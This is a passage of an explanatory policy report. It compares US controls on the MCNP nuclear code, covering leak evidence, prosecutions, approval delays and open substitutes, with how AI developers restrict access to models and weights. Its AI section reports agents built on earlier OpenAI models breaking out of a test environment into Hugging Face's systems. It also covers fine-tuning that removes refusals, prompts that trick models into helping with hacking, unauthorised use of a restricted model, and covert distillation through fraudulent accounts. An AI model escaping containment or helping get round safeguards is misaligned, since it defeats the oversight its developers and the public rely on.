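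### What "without issue" could mean

In June 2023 Valentine told a workshop that RSICC had distributed over 150,000 software and data packages "without issue", but he didn't say what would count as an issue. In the same talk he said that the Energy Department's inspector general, the FBI and the "U.S. Attorney General's Office" had used RSICC's licensing records in several investigations of its customers. Both statements can be true if he meant that RSICC itself had made no serious mistakes, such as sending a code to someone on a list of barred parties.

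RSICC keeps records of its requests and licences, so it is well placed to notice a mistake like that. It can't see when a student gives a friend a copy or an engineer keeps using the code in a new job. Even if hundreds of customers had done this, Valentine could have made the same claim in good faith.

The investigations concerned customers, whom RSICC had already approved. Valentine didn't say what investigators suspected them of, and it may have had nothing to do with software. A record of someone's employer and stated project could help, for example, in a case about secret work for a foreign company. Bowen, Valentine and Henley (2023), in *Nuclear Criticality Safety Repository, Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC)*, add that the government has "solicited" records for civil and criminal prosecutions. They don't name a case, and a request for records doesn't show that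 the records affected the outcome.

Valentine repeated the sentence about investigations almost word for word in December 2024, but RSICC reuses its slides, so the repetition isn't a sign of new cases. A line about an expected NNSA letter on SCALE also appears in both a February 2023 presentation by Bowen and colleagues and a December 2024 slide. The line was therefore probably out of date by then, and NNSA probably did assert control over SCALE in early 2023, as RSICC tells its customers.

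### What auditors found

The clearest public evidence of leaks comes from a 2021 report by the Energy Department's Office of Inspector General, *The Department of Energy's Control of Nuclear Reactor Safety Software Codes*. According to the report, several federal agencies had found foreign organisations that held, used or intended to use American nuclear technology, and on several occasions the organisations had obtained it by improper or potentially illegal means. NNSA told the auditors that this didn't necessarily mean the department had made an unauthorized transfer, and that a third party had probably passed the technology on.

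The auditors also found that controls at the sites they reviewed were adequate and worked as intended. Both findings can be true, because a laboratory can check every recipient correctly and still lose control of a code when one of them passes it on. The auditors' main criticism was that each site had its own procedures and that the department had no coordinated oversight of how people used and distributed the codes.

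The department has not released the full report, and the public summary doesn't name the codes, the sites or the foreign organisations. "Reactor safety" codes sound more like RELAP, which simulates accidents, than MCNP. RSICC has handled requests for both, so we can't tell from the summary whether RSICC was involved.

The shortage of known violations is also weaker evidence that the system works if officials rarely look for them. *Nuclear Commerce* (2014), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found that the Energy Department monitored compliance with Part 810 mainly by reading exporters' own reports. Officials analysed fewer than 10% of these in depth and had no procedure for picking out the riskiest. They had never taken formal action over a violation, and the Justice Department knew of no prosecutions from 2008 to 2013.

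NNSA has since begun audit visits to exporters. It did not adopt the risk-based selection of reports that GAO recommended, arguing that its general authorizations already take risk into account. The problem dates back to at least 1986, when GAO's *Nuclear nonproliferation. DOE has insufficient control over nuclear technology exports* found that exporters had sent significant information about nuclear facilities to other countries without any review by DOE.

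Universities request more copies of MCNP than any other group of customers, so their own checks matter. In a separate review, GAO visited nine universities and found that seven broadly followed the State and Commerce Departments' export compliance guidelines. Some had gaps in risk assessments, training, internal audits and compliance manuals. An internal audit is one of the few ways a university might find an unlicensed copy on a laboratory computer.

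The DOE Office of Inspector General also looked into a hotline complaint that NNSA's laboratories were breaking export rules when they published research. The office did not substantiate the complaint, according to Defense Daily's *Office of Inspector General 'Did Not Substantiate' That NNSA Not Following Export*, but its report, *Allegation Regarding National Nuclear Security Administration Laboratories Not Following Export Control Regulations* (2025), made two recommendations. The complaint was about publications, so it has little bearing on RSICC's distribution of software.

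### The Allen Ho case

In April 2016, prosecutors charged Allen Ho, a naturalised American nuclear engineer, under the Atomic Energy Act. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2016) accuses him of recruiting American experts to help China General Nuclear Power Company, a state-owned reactor company, without the Secretary of Energy's authorization. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy and was sentenced to 24 months in prison and a $20,000 fine, according to the department's *U.S. Nuclear Engineer Sentenced to 24 Months in Prison*.

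The case involved computer codes, but RSICC isn't known to have supplied any of them. The company wanted an American engineer to help verify and validate three programs, which means checking that they solve their equations correctly and match reality. PINE models nuclear fuel, COCO simulates neutrons in three dimensions, and MAPLE maps the neutrons in a reactor core. All three are Chinese codes, according to the indictment. Another expert helped debug two fuel performance codes, JASMINE and COPERNIC. The indictment doesn't mention MCNP, SCALE or RSICC.

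The company already had software and wanted people who could tell whether the software's answers were right. Valentine had said that MCNP's advantage over similar codes was its thorough validation. Restricting copies of MCNP does not stop experts from helping a foreign company validate its own program. Part 810 controls that help separately, as assistance.

The case also shows that a violation can go on for many years, since prosecutors dated the conspiracy from 1997, about 19 years before the indictment. According to King's College London's *US engineer sentenced in nuclear espionage case*, a Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) employee admitted to the utility's inspector general that he had supplied sensitive information. The TVA contacted the FBI, and the employee pleaded guilty and cooperated. None of these steps depended on a register of licensed software.

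### Two cases of software leaving the country

Two other cases did involve people taking software abroad, or trying to. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2024) describes a contractor employee at Idaho National Laboratory who tried to board a flight to South Korea with reactor design software that Part 810 controls. The laboratory dismissed the employee. Investigators found from the employee's government emails and chats that the employee knew about the restrictions and had been in contact with a foreign government. The investigation was still open at the end of March 2024.

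The software belonged to Idaho, and the report doesn't mention RSICC. A check by country would have been a poor way to catch this person, since South Korea is one of the largest foreign recipients of RSICC's own packages.

The earlier case concerned Mohammad Reza Alavi, who used staff-training software from the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona after leaving his job there. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian convicted of accessing computer to use US nuclear plant software*, the jury convicted him of illegally accessing a protected computer but could not agree on whether he had stolen the software or illegally exported it to Iran. He later pleaded guilty to transporting stolen goods, and a judge sentenced him to 15 months in prison. The export charge came under the trade embargo on Iran, not Part 810, and the software was not an RSICC package.

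### Papers that name MCNP

Scientific papers also provide evidence, because authors usually name the code they used and often its version. Researchers at Iranian universities have published papers that name MCNP, many of them on medical physics or shielding. RSICC's export control agreement bars distribution to Iranian citizens and companies, so these papers are a sign that people use the code where RSICC may not send it, though they don't show how the researchers got it.

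| Possible explanation | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The authors have an old copy from before the current controls | An early version of the code | A version that came out after the controls began |
| A collaborator elsewhere ran the calculation | A co-author at an institution with licensed users | All the authors work in the barred country |
| The government approved access | An authorization or an account on the secure server | No record of the authors at RSICC or NNSA |
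| Someone passed on a copy without permission | A recent version and no lawful route to it | Evidence for any of the other explanations |

The version is the most useful clue. A copy of MCNP 6.2, for example, can't date from the 1980s. But even a paper that mentions the newest version doesn't prove that the code leaked, because a licensed collaborator could have run the calculation and shared only the results. That might still break sanctions law. An author might also cite MCNP for somebody else's results without having run it.

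Papers from unsanctioned countries outside Appendix A are weaker evidence, because researchers there may be able to get the code lawfully. GAO described an application to export a computer program to a Chinese university for teaching and research. The State Department took almost two years to agree, mostly because it was waiting for assurances from the Chinese government. GAO didn't name the program, but a paper from that university might well name a controlled American code that its authors hold legally.

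RSICC could test some of these explanations by comparing authors' names and code versions with its customer list. It hasn't said publicly whether it does this.

### What a record of licensees can do

Investigators can use the register to check whether a person who has the code should have it. Thousands of foreigners have lawful copies of MCNP, so finding one on an engineer's laptop in Prague would prove nothing by itself. An investigator can check the engineer's name, version, employer and stated use against the register, which can also quickly clear an innocent person.

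It's less useful for finding out who leaked a copy. If investigators found MCNP's source code at an unapproved laboratory, they could rule out everyone who had only the executable or a different version, but that could still leave many names. If RSICC sends everyone identical files, nothing in the copy itself shows who leaked it. A hidden mark unique to each customer would help, but RSICC hasn't said whether it uses one. Without one, investigators would need other evidence, such as emails or travel records.

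The signed agreement is probably most useful in court. To convict someone under the Atomic Energy Act, prosecutors must show that the violation was wilful. In the Idaho case, investigators could search the government's own email system for evidence of knowledge. A private company's or a student's messages may be harder to get, but anyone who gets a code from RSICC has accepted written terms about exporting it. The agreement can't prove that an export happened, though, and export was one of the charges on which Alavi's jury deadlocked.

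The register may also deter people from sharing the code, since each licensee knows that RSICC has their name and a promise from them. The known cases show little sign of this. One of the experts Ho recruited wrote in 2009 that they should check for "any legal issues" before taking part in a technology transfer to China, and travelled there the next year anyway. But these cases are a biased sample, because people who read the agreement and then refuse to give a colleague a copy don't appear in indictments.

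Deterrence also works best on people whom American courts can reach. Prosecutors might be able to punish a customer who sends a copy abroad, but they can rarely retrieve the copy or do much about the person who received it.

### Why nobody can measure the effect directly

The number of known cases depends on how many copies leak and how many of those leaks someone discovers, so the same handful of cases could come from a system that almost never leaks or from one that leaks often. Valentine reported over 28,000 copies of MCNP since 2010. The rates in this table are invented.

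| Share of copies passed on | Leaks among 28,000 copies | Share of leaks discovered | Known cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | About 3 | All | About 3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 28 | 1 in 10 | About 3 |
| 1 in 100 | 280 | 1 in 100 | About 3 |

Nobody knows what share of leaked copies is discovered, because the undiscovered ones can't be counted. Even an accurate count of leaks would not fully measure the harm, because a weapons programme needs only one copy, which it can duplicate.

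The people the system turns away are also mostly invisible. According to GAO, the Energy Department approved 89 specific authorizations from 2008 through 2013 and denied none. That count of denials leaves out cases like one GAO heard about, in which an Indian engineer at an American nuclear plant left the job before the authorization came through, after a 14-month process. It also leaves out anyone RSICC turned down without a formal application to the Secretary, and anyone who never applied because they expected a refusal. If these people later got the code from a friend, RSICC would have no reason to know.

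The current system is hardest to compare with one in which anyone could download MCNP. Some people who can't get the code now would use it for hospital shielding, and a few might use it for something dangerous, but nobody can observe either group.

Changes to the rules allow a partial test. Thailand lost its general authorization in 2015 and regained it in 2026. A researcher could look for papers published between those years whose authors all worked only in Thailand and used a version of MCNP released after 2015, then ask NNSA how many of the authors had specific authorizations. If many had none, people were getting the code without permission. If such papers were rare, the control was probably keeping the code from ordinary scientists. The study would reveal little about weapons programmes, which have good reason not to publish their calculations.

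## What does control cost legitimate users, and do open codes undercut it?

For people whom the government eventually approves, the main burden is waiting. The Secretary of Energy's specific authorizations took 130 days on average in the 1990s and later almost 400, according to a Nuclear Innovation Alliance study summarised in the Nuclear Energy Institute's *New Study Calls for Reforms to Speed Up Nuclear Exports*. Both organisations campaign for faster approvals, but the government's own figures are similar.

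### Where the time goes

GAO divided the review of the 89 authorizations from 2008 through 2013 into three stages. NNSA first analyses the application, then other departments comment on it, and finally lawyers and officials prepare the case for the Secretary. The Energy Department aimed to finish each of the first two stages within 30 days. It missed the first target in 80 cases and the second in 85.

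The table gives the median time in days. "Deemed exports" are transfers to foreigners inside the United States.

| Stage | Target | Deemed exports | Other exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| First analysis | 30 | 122 | 66 |
| Review by other departments | 30 | 49 | 122.5 |
| Final review | None | 285 | 113.5 |

The medians add up to 456 days for deemed exports and 302 for the rest. Adding medians gives only a rough total, and there were just 18 deemed exports, so a few stuck applications could have distorted the figures. Still, the large gap is surprising, because the Energy Department blames its worst delays on waiting for foreign governments' written assurances, which deemed exports don't need. Deemed exports were slower because of the department's own two stages.

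In one slow case that GAO examined, the Defense Department restricted what certain foreign nationals could see where they would work. NNSA held the application for ten months while the Defense Department reconsidered, and the Defense Department dropped the restrictions after examining the people's backgrounds. The review took 824 days in all. In another case, the Energy Department's lawyers had concerns about the paperwork for Indian nationals at an American nuclear facility, and the same concerns delayed nine other applications. The Secretary approved the request within two weeks after the lawyers revised the paperwork.

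In 2010 the State Department partly solved this problem for exports abroad by agreeing with the United Arab Emirates on a standard text for these assurances, so diplomats didn't have to negotiate each one separately.

Companies also lose work because of these controls. One exporter told GAO that its Chinese clients had advised it not to bid on jobs that would need a specific authorization. A utility association said its members could either delay hiring a foreign engineer or hire one who couldn't yet do the whole job. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Export Control Reform* claims that other leading supplier countries take five weeks to three months to grant an equivalent permission.

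### What has changed since

Part 810 approvals took an average of 14 months in fiscal 2017, according to the Department of Energy's *Annual Report on Part 810 Processing FY 2017* (2019). The average fell to eight months the next year, which the department's *Transfers of Civil Nuclear Technology* (2019) attributes partly to reviewers working at the same time instead of one after another. It was nine months in fiscal 2019, or about six without three delayed applications for China, according to the department's *Transfers of Civil Nuclear Technology* (2020).

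The Department of Energy's *Transfers of Civil Nuclear Technology* (2021) again gives an average approval time of nine months, for fiscal 2020. But that average covers only approved applications, and the department starts counting only when it has all the information it needs from the applicant. That year the Secretary approved 15 applications and denied four, and applicants withdrew another ten.

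Morgan Lewis' *NNSA Issues Part 810 Report to Congress for FY 2019* (2020) suggests another reason for caution. If more of the applications were for deemed exports, which don't need a reply from a foreign government, the average processing time would fall without any improvement in the process. Deemed exports used to take longer in GAO's figures, which counts against this explanation, but it could still be right if the department has since sped up its internal stages.

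Some of the improvement came from better administration. The department set new time targets in December 2015, GAO reports, and then opened e810, a website where exporters apply and file reports. The first version had no fields for some required information, so officials had to write back for it. An upgrade at the end of fiscal 2024 added the fields and let most government reviewers work inside the system. Exporters have been slow to adopt e810. The Department of Energy's *Supporting Statement for Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2026) puts its share of submissions at 27% in fiscal 2022 and 34% in fiscal 2024. Most of the rest arrive by email.

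In 2015 the Energy Department refused the industry's request for a deadline. *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (2025), a presidential order, now requires the Secretary to decide within 30 days. That period begins only after the department has finished its own analysis, and it excludes any wait for the State Department or a foreign government. Based on GAO's figures, the order would do most to shorten the final review of deemed exports, which took a median of 285 days. The order doesn't limit the time for the first analysis, so officials could meet the deadline by spending longer on that stage.

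Adding a country to Appendix A immediately removes most of the waiting. When the department added Thailand in 2026, Morgan Lewis told companies they could withdraw pending applications for Thai nationals if the technology was now generally authorized. The 2025 order also directs the State Department to pursue at least 20 new nuclear cooperation agreements, the usual route onto the list, by the end of the 120th Congress in January 2029.

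### Students and courses

These averages are for formal applications, most of them from companies. It's unclear how closely NNSA follows the same process when RSICC refers an individual student's request for MCNP. Neither RSICC's April newsletter nor the Advanced Reactors and Fuel Cycles group's guide for students at Illinois gives a normal waiting time. The closest published figure is Idaho's four to eight weeks for its own codes.

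If a request did take nine months, a student who applied in early September would get an answer in June, after the course had ended. Even Idaho's eight weeks would take up about half a semester.

The best-documented delays for individuals are at Los Alamos. The April newsletter lists nine MCNP classes in 2026, and non-US citizens must register for each one 80 days before it starts. Five of those deadlines had passed when the issue came out. A French engineer who learned of the classes from it could attend none before 31 August, while Americans could still register for the June classes.

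A foreigner who registered on the last day, 13 March, for the June class on nuclear safeguards and waited the normal minimum of 60 days would have had an answer around 12 May, but LANL stopped giving refunds for withdrawals after 4 May. Applicants need an MCNP licence first, so the wait for the class follows the wait for the licence. For Priya, the invented Indian doctoral student, the Energy Department would make both decisions.

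Sara Pozzi, the Michigan professor who doubted that MCNP posed much of a risk, told FedScoop that some foreign students in her radiation shielding class had had trouble getting the code and that quick access would be very helpful. Some of them instead used the open-source Geant4, which she said often gives similar results but takes much longer to run.

A slower code gives less accurate results for the same computing time. Halving the random error takes four times as many particles, so if a code were ten times slower (an invented figure), a student's error would be about three times as large. That may not matter in a class exercise on a thin slab, but it could make the result useless behind a thick shield, where few particles get through.

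Pozzi described one class and didn't say how many students had trouble. A university officer told GAO that Part 810 makes it easier for foreign competitors to recruit students and faculty. Nobody seems to have counted the students who chose another topic or another country because of the controls.

### What people can use instead

Geant4 is one of several codes that follow particles one at a time, as MCNP does.

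| Code | Where it comes from | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMC | Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | Anyone, with the source code |
| Geant4 | An international collaboration that grew out of the CERN particle physics laboratory | Anyone, with the source code |
| PHITS | Japan Atomic Energy Agency | People who apply, free of charge |
| Serpent | VTT, Finland's state research centre | Licensed researchers, in the United States through RSICC |
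| MCU | Kurchatov Institute, Moscow | The institute decides |
| RMC | Tsinghua University, Beijing | The university decides |

OpenMC is the closest open equivalent for reactor work. Paul Romano, Benoit Forget and their colleagues at MIT began it around 2011 and presented it mainly as a code for very large parallel computers, on which many older codes ran inefficiently. Their motive was technical, but publishing the source also put OpenMC outside Part 810, which doesn't apply to published technology. Priya can therefore download it on her first day, change it, and run it on any computer.

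Geant4 is less convenient for a beginner than MCNP, because a user typically writes a program around it, whereas an MCNP user writes a text file describing the problem. Particle physicists designed Geant4 to simulate their detectors. PHITS is popular for work on accelerators and medical radiation.

Choosing Serpent doesn't let American students avoid RSICC, which distributes it and asks for the same kind of end-use statement. The example statement in the Illinois guide is from a student who wants to use Serpent to calculate averaged cross-sections for the safety analysis of molten salt reactors. If Priya asked for Serpent instead of MCNP, her request would still go to the Energy Department.

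All the codes in the table can draw on much the same measurements of how particles interact with atoms. OpenMC, Serpent and PHITS can use data files in the format that Los Alamos publishes. If two codes use the same interaction data to simulate the same objects, their answers should agree to within the random error unless they treat some part of the physics differently. Small differences of that kind exist, such as the one in detector estimates that MCNP's developers corrected in version 6.3.1.

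A substitute is therefore most likely to agree with MCNP on ordinary problems, and most likely to fall short when the user needs MCNP's shortcuts for thick shields or a long record of tests on similar problems.

### Validation, and who needs it

Timothy Valentine, RSICC's director, defended MCNP by saying that many similar codes are less thoroughly validated and less computationally capable. Validation matters because engineers use the size of a code's disagreement with experiments to judge how far to trust it on similar problems.

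Criticality safety provides an example. Engineers calculate a number called *k*, which is 1 when a chain reaction just sustains itself and lower when it dies out. Suppose a regulator wants stored fuel to stay at least 0.05 below 1, plus an allowance for errors in the code. The figures here are invented:

- For a code that its users have compared with many similar experiments, the allowance is 0.01, so the engineer can fill the store until the calculated *k* reaches 0.94.
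- For a code with few comparisons, the allowance is 0.03, and the limit is 0.92.

By "excess conservatism", Valentine meant that the second engineer must space the fuel more widely or store less of it, even if the second code is just as accurate.

His reply was probably fair when he gave it around 2016. OpenMC was then about five years old, and MCNP had decades of comparisons behind it. He said "many" codes, which left room for exceptions. The claim is weaker now, at least for ordinary reactor and criticality calculations, because developers and users of the open codes have had another ten years to test them against the same published experiments. Validation is also specific to the kind of problem as well as the code, so MCNP's record on fuel storage is little evidence that it will be accurate for a new kind of fusion shield. MCNP likely keeps an advantage with regulators who already know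 it, since an engineer who uses a less familiar code has to do more to justify the result.

But the reply is a better argument for the value of MCNP than for controlling it. The people who most need a validated code are those who have to convince a regulator, such as a hospital physicist or Jana, the invented Czech engineer. A secret weapons programme has no regulator to satisfy, so it could make do with rougher answers, or check them with its own experiments if it has the facilities.

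Validation still matters to some organisations that the government worries about. China General Nuclear wanted an American engineer to help validate its own codes, although those were for reactors. A state with trained physicists but few experiments would benefit from a code that others have already tested. Restrictions on MCNP could slow such a state down, but they would do much less to Russia or China, which have their own codes.

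### Does a free substitute make the control pointless?

The argument that open codes undercut control is that anyone RSICC refuses can download OpenMC the same day, so the rule inconveniences legitimate users without stopping anyone dangerous. The Energy Department rejected a version of this argument for reactor technology in 2015.

The argument is weaker than it seems, because a good substitute reduces the control's burden on legitimate users as well as its benefit. If OpenMC can do everything Priya needs, refusing her MCNP does her little harm. If it can't, she loses more, but so does someone who wants the code for a weapon. The control makes sense only if losing MCNP hinders dangerous users more than honest ones, by enough to justify the delays and paperwork.

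Honest users need MCNP's validation more than weapon designers do, which counts against the control. The comparison is closer on convenience, because MCNP's manual, worked examples and test problems save time for anyone. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists thought that partial help with weapon design was reason enough for caution, and on his view even a modest delay to a weapons project could justify a great deal of inconvenience to students. But the delay from withholding MCNP has probably shrunk as OpenMC has improved, while students still have to wait for access.

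RSICC also loses information when people use substitutes. If a refused student runs Geant4 on a laptop, RSICC has no record of the calculation, as it would if the student had used its secure server. It also loses a possible contributor, since the Illinois guide tells students to expect to be asked whether they will send back any significant enhancements they make. A student who improves OpenMC instead makes it better for everyone, including people whom RSICC would refuse.

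## How is access to AI models and their weights controlled now?

The United States doesn't currently license AI model weights the way it licenses MCNP under Part 810, so the companies that develop the models mostly decide who gets access. Some publish the weights, but those with the most capable models usually keep the weights private and sell access to the models over the internet. In 2026 two of these companies, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), reserved their models' strongest hacking abilities for customers they had vetted.

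### Structured access

*Structured access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes an alternative to publishing AI systems, in which the developer keeps the system and lets others use it. This can work because software is a tool that people can use without having a copy, as well as information they can share. The developer has to restrict what people do with the system and stop them from escaping the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. Shevlane thought cloud services suited this best, because developers have much less control over a program on someone else's machine. RSICC's secure server, which opened in 2015, works on the same principle.

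Researchers who test models for dangers fit badly into this scheme, because they often need to look inside a model or change it. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, asked how much access such people need. They distinguish between four kinds:

- sampling, which means sending the model questions and reading its answers
- inspecting the calculations inside the model
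- fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new examples
- modifying the model's internal workings directly

If a model refuses all questions about making poisons, a researcher testing whether it could help someone make one may see only refusals when sampling from it. Fine-tuning could remove the refusals and show what the model can do. A company can offer fine-tuning as a service without handing over the weights. Bucknall and Trager proposed giving researchers the minimum access sufficient for their work.

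Companies still largely decide what that minimum is. The European Union's Code of Practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, but doesn't define the term in practical terms. RUSI, a British defence think tank, brought about 40 specialists together in May 2026 to work on the question. According to RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, there was still no shared working definition of access, risk or adequate safeguards.

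### What the user receives

| Form of access | What the user receives | Who can have it | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | The file | Anyone | No |
| Gated download | The file | People who apply and accept conditions | No |
| General hosted access | Use of the model on the provider's computers | Most paying customers | Yes |
| Hosted access for vetted users | The same, with fewer safeguards | People and organisations that pass extra checks | Yes |

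OpenAI has used both ends of this range. In August 2025 it published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute them. Before the release, its staff trained the larger model to be as harmful as they could make it in biology and hacking, and judged that it still fell short of the capability level the company calls "High". They had to test this before release because OpenAI cannot recall published weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can retrain the model to stop refusing requests.

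### Gated download and the LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023. It offered the weights for non-commercial research to people in universities, governments, civil society and industry laboratories, and considered applications case by case. About a week later, someone posted the files as a torrent on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People who download a torrent also supply it to others, so taking down one server would not have stopped the copying. Meta asked some websites to remove copies, but it defended its release policy and kept approving researchers.

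The licence forbade recipients to pass on the weights, as RSICC's licence does for MCNP, but one person ignored that condition and leaked them. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a free program that could run the smallest LLaMA model on a laptop, so people with the leaked file no longer needed a research cluster to use it. In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive to ask how the company had assessed the risks before releasing LLaMA.

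Publishers still gate some model weights, but now mainly to make people accept a licence. Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing AI models, lets a publisher require visitors to log in, share contact details and agree to conditions before they download. The publisher can review the requests or approve everyone automatically. For its later Llama models, Meta asked for a name, date of birth, country and employer or university, but it allowed most commercial use and let recipients redistribute the weights if they passed on the licence. Other users have posted ungated copies, so people can often get the same files without filling in Meta's form.

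### General hosted access

OpenAI gives users access to GPT-6 Astra without giving them its weights. It released the model to a limited set of organisations first, on 3 September 2026. Paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were due to get access within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

Ordinary customers go through few checks compared with RSICC's applicants. The strictest checks apply to organisations that connect their own software to OpenAI's models. Someone from the organisation may have to submit a government-issued identity document, not a scan or screenshot of one, and a matching selfie. This is more evidence of identity than applicants must provide on RSICC's registration form.

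The companies also restrict access by location. OpenAI and Anthropic sell only in countries on their own lists, which leave out China and Russia. In September 2025 Anthropic also began excluding any company that is more than half owned by companies based in an unsupported country. A Chinese citizen who lives in Paris can presumably open a Claude account, but the Paris subsidiary of a Chinese company can't. RSICC would be more concerned about the person's citizenship.

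Most of the control comes after the customer has an account. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company trains the model to refuse harmful requests, screens inputs and outputs with separate programs, and investigates suspicious accounts. Accounts it considers risky get a model that refuses more. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to trick the model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The other layers might have caught some of the 8.5% that Astra didn't refuse. These are the company's own tests, and real attackers can keep trying new prompts.

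OpenAI also monitors Astra itself, since a developer can be held responsible for what its model does as well as what its users ask for. In July 2026, agents built on earlier OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI now runs programs that check Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task that looks unauthorised.

### Extra checks for stronger hacking abilities

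Finding software flaws helps both defenders and attackers, so OpenAI verifies users before giving them a more permissive model for this work. It released that model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to vetted customers in April 2026 and planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

The programme is now called Daybreak, and OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes its two tiers. Daybreak Blue, meant for most defenders, removes the screening programs around a general model. Daybreak Red is for people who test security by attacking it, and gives them a separate model that OpenAI trained to refuse less. The company measured how often each version completes requests for advanced hacking work, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack.

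| Model and type of access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the screening barely changed the result because GPT-5.6 Sol itself still refused almost everything in this test. Blue is more useful for tasks that the model would do but the screening would block. The vetting for Red matters most for the most dangerous requests, since the model it unlocks rarely refuses.

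Individual applicants must be at least 18 and describe the defensive work they want to do. OpenAI considers their identity, the risk, the intended use and whether they can strengthen cybersecurity more widely, and says approval isn't automatic. Since 1 September 2026 it has required individual members to log in with a hardware security key, a small device that protects an account even if the password is stolen. Members also make legal declarations about their use, which OpenAI monitors.

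Organisations submit a form and then go through a "Know Your Business" check by the identity firm Persona, which verifies the company rather than a person. OpenAI does its own review and decides which tiers and users to approve, with a separate decision for Red.

Citizenship isn't among these published criteria, and OpenAI has given foreign defenders access. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, Ukraine's digital ministry and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland. Most of these represent allies whose citizens could also get MCNP without case-by-case permission. Ukraine is also on Appendix A, with conditions.

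OpenAI went further with Astra, the first model it has rated "Critical" for hacking. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction. At first, only a small group of "alpha testers" could use Astra for advanced security work. They include the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026), but OpenAI declined to name them. RSICC doesn't publish its customers' names either, but its government regulators can see them. Outsiders know little about how OpenAI chose its testers.

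In November OpenAI offered a limited number of Red customers a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, which it says is better than Astra at most hacking tasks. By then, it said, "thousands" of security professionals were in Daybreak. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports that some security researchers complained that the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Their complaint resembles the argument about open codes and MCNP. It is stronger here if the open models are nearly as good as the hosted one, and weaker if the hosted model can find flaws that the open ones miss.

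### One model under two names

In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted, to what it called a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. That group got access through Project Glasswing, a programme Anthropic runs in collaboration with the US government. Both models are now at version 5.1.

When Fable 5's safeguards detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry that they should block, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. TechSpot reported that the switch happens silently, and Anthropic says it happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* notes that Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days. Staff can therefore look back at a user's requests, which is also an advantage of RSICC's server.

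Anthropic gave access to Mythos 5 to Glasswing's partners, the US government and some approved biology researchers, and planned a broader programme for trusted users later. At launch it relied more on invitations than applications, so an independent security researcher had a clearer route to Daybreak than to Mythos.

In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorised users had been using an earlier version, Claude Mythos Preview, through the systems of one of Anthropic's contractors. Anthropic said it was investigating. The users apparently never had the weights, so Anthropic could end their access by closing that route, whereas Meta could not cut off people who had already downloaded LLaMA's weights.

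### Copying a model through its answers

Someone who can only use a hosted model can still copy some of its abilities by distillation. They send the hosted model, or "teacher", many questions, save the replies, and train their own model, the "student", to give the same replies.

A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. During training, a program compares the student's probabilities with what the teacher wrote. The penalty for each token is

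penalty = −ln(probability the student gave to the teacher's token)

The penalty is 0.69 if the student gave the teacher's token a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if it gave 0.9. The program adjusts the student's weights slightly to reduce the penalty and repeats this over the whole collection of answers. The student learns to answer in a similar way to the teacher, although its weights are different and it may be much smaller.

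The clearest public recipe is for Alpaca, a model that researchers at Stanford University released in March 2023. They started with 175 human-written examples of instructions and answers and had an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, produce 52,000 more for less than $500. They then fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA model on these for about three hours, which cost less than $100. In a blind comparison, five of the researchers preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times.

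The people who built the model ran that test themselves, and it was small. Later that year, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, found that student models of this kind copied ChatGPT's style well but closed little of the gap in factual accuracy. Human judges tended to overrate them because their answers sounded right. A few thousand answers on general subjects therefore won't reproduce a leading model. Training on far more answers, concentrated on one skill such as programming, can probably transfer more of that skill.

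In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of a much larger effort, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic said it had linked the accounts to the companies through network addresses and other technical data.

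This is the best-documented case of distillation against a provider's wishes, although the claims come from a competitor and outsiders can't check the data. The number of exchanges also doesn't measure how much the student models improved. But if the claims are right, restrictions by country did not keep these companies out. The 24,000 accounts averaged only about 670 exchanges each, which would not look unusual for a business customer.

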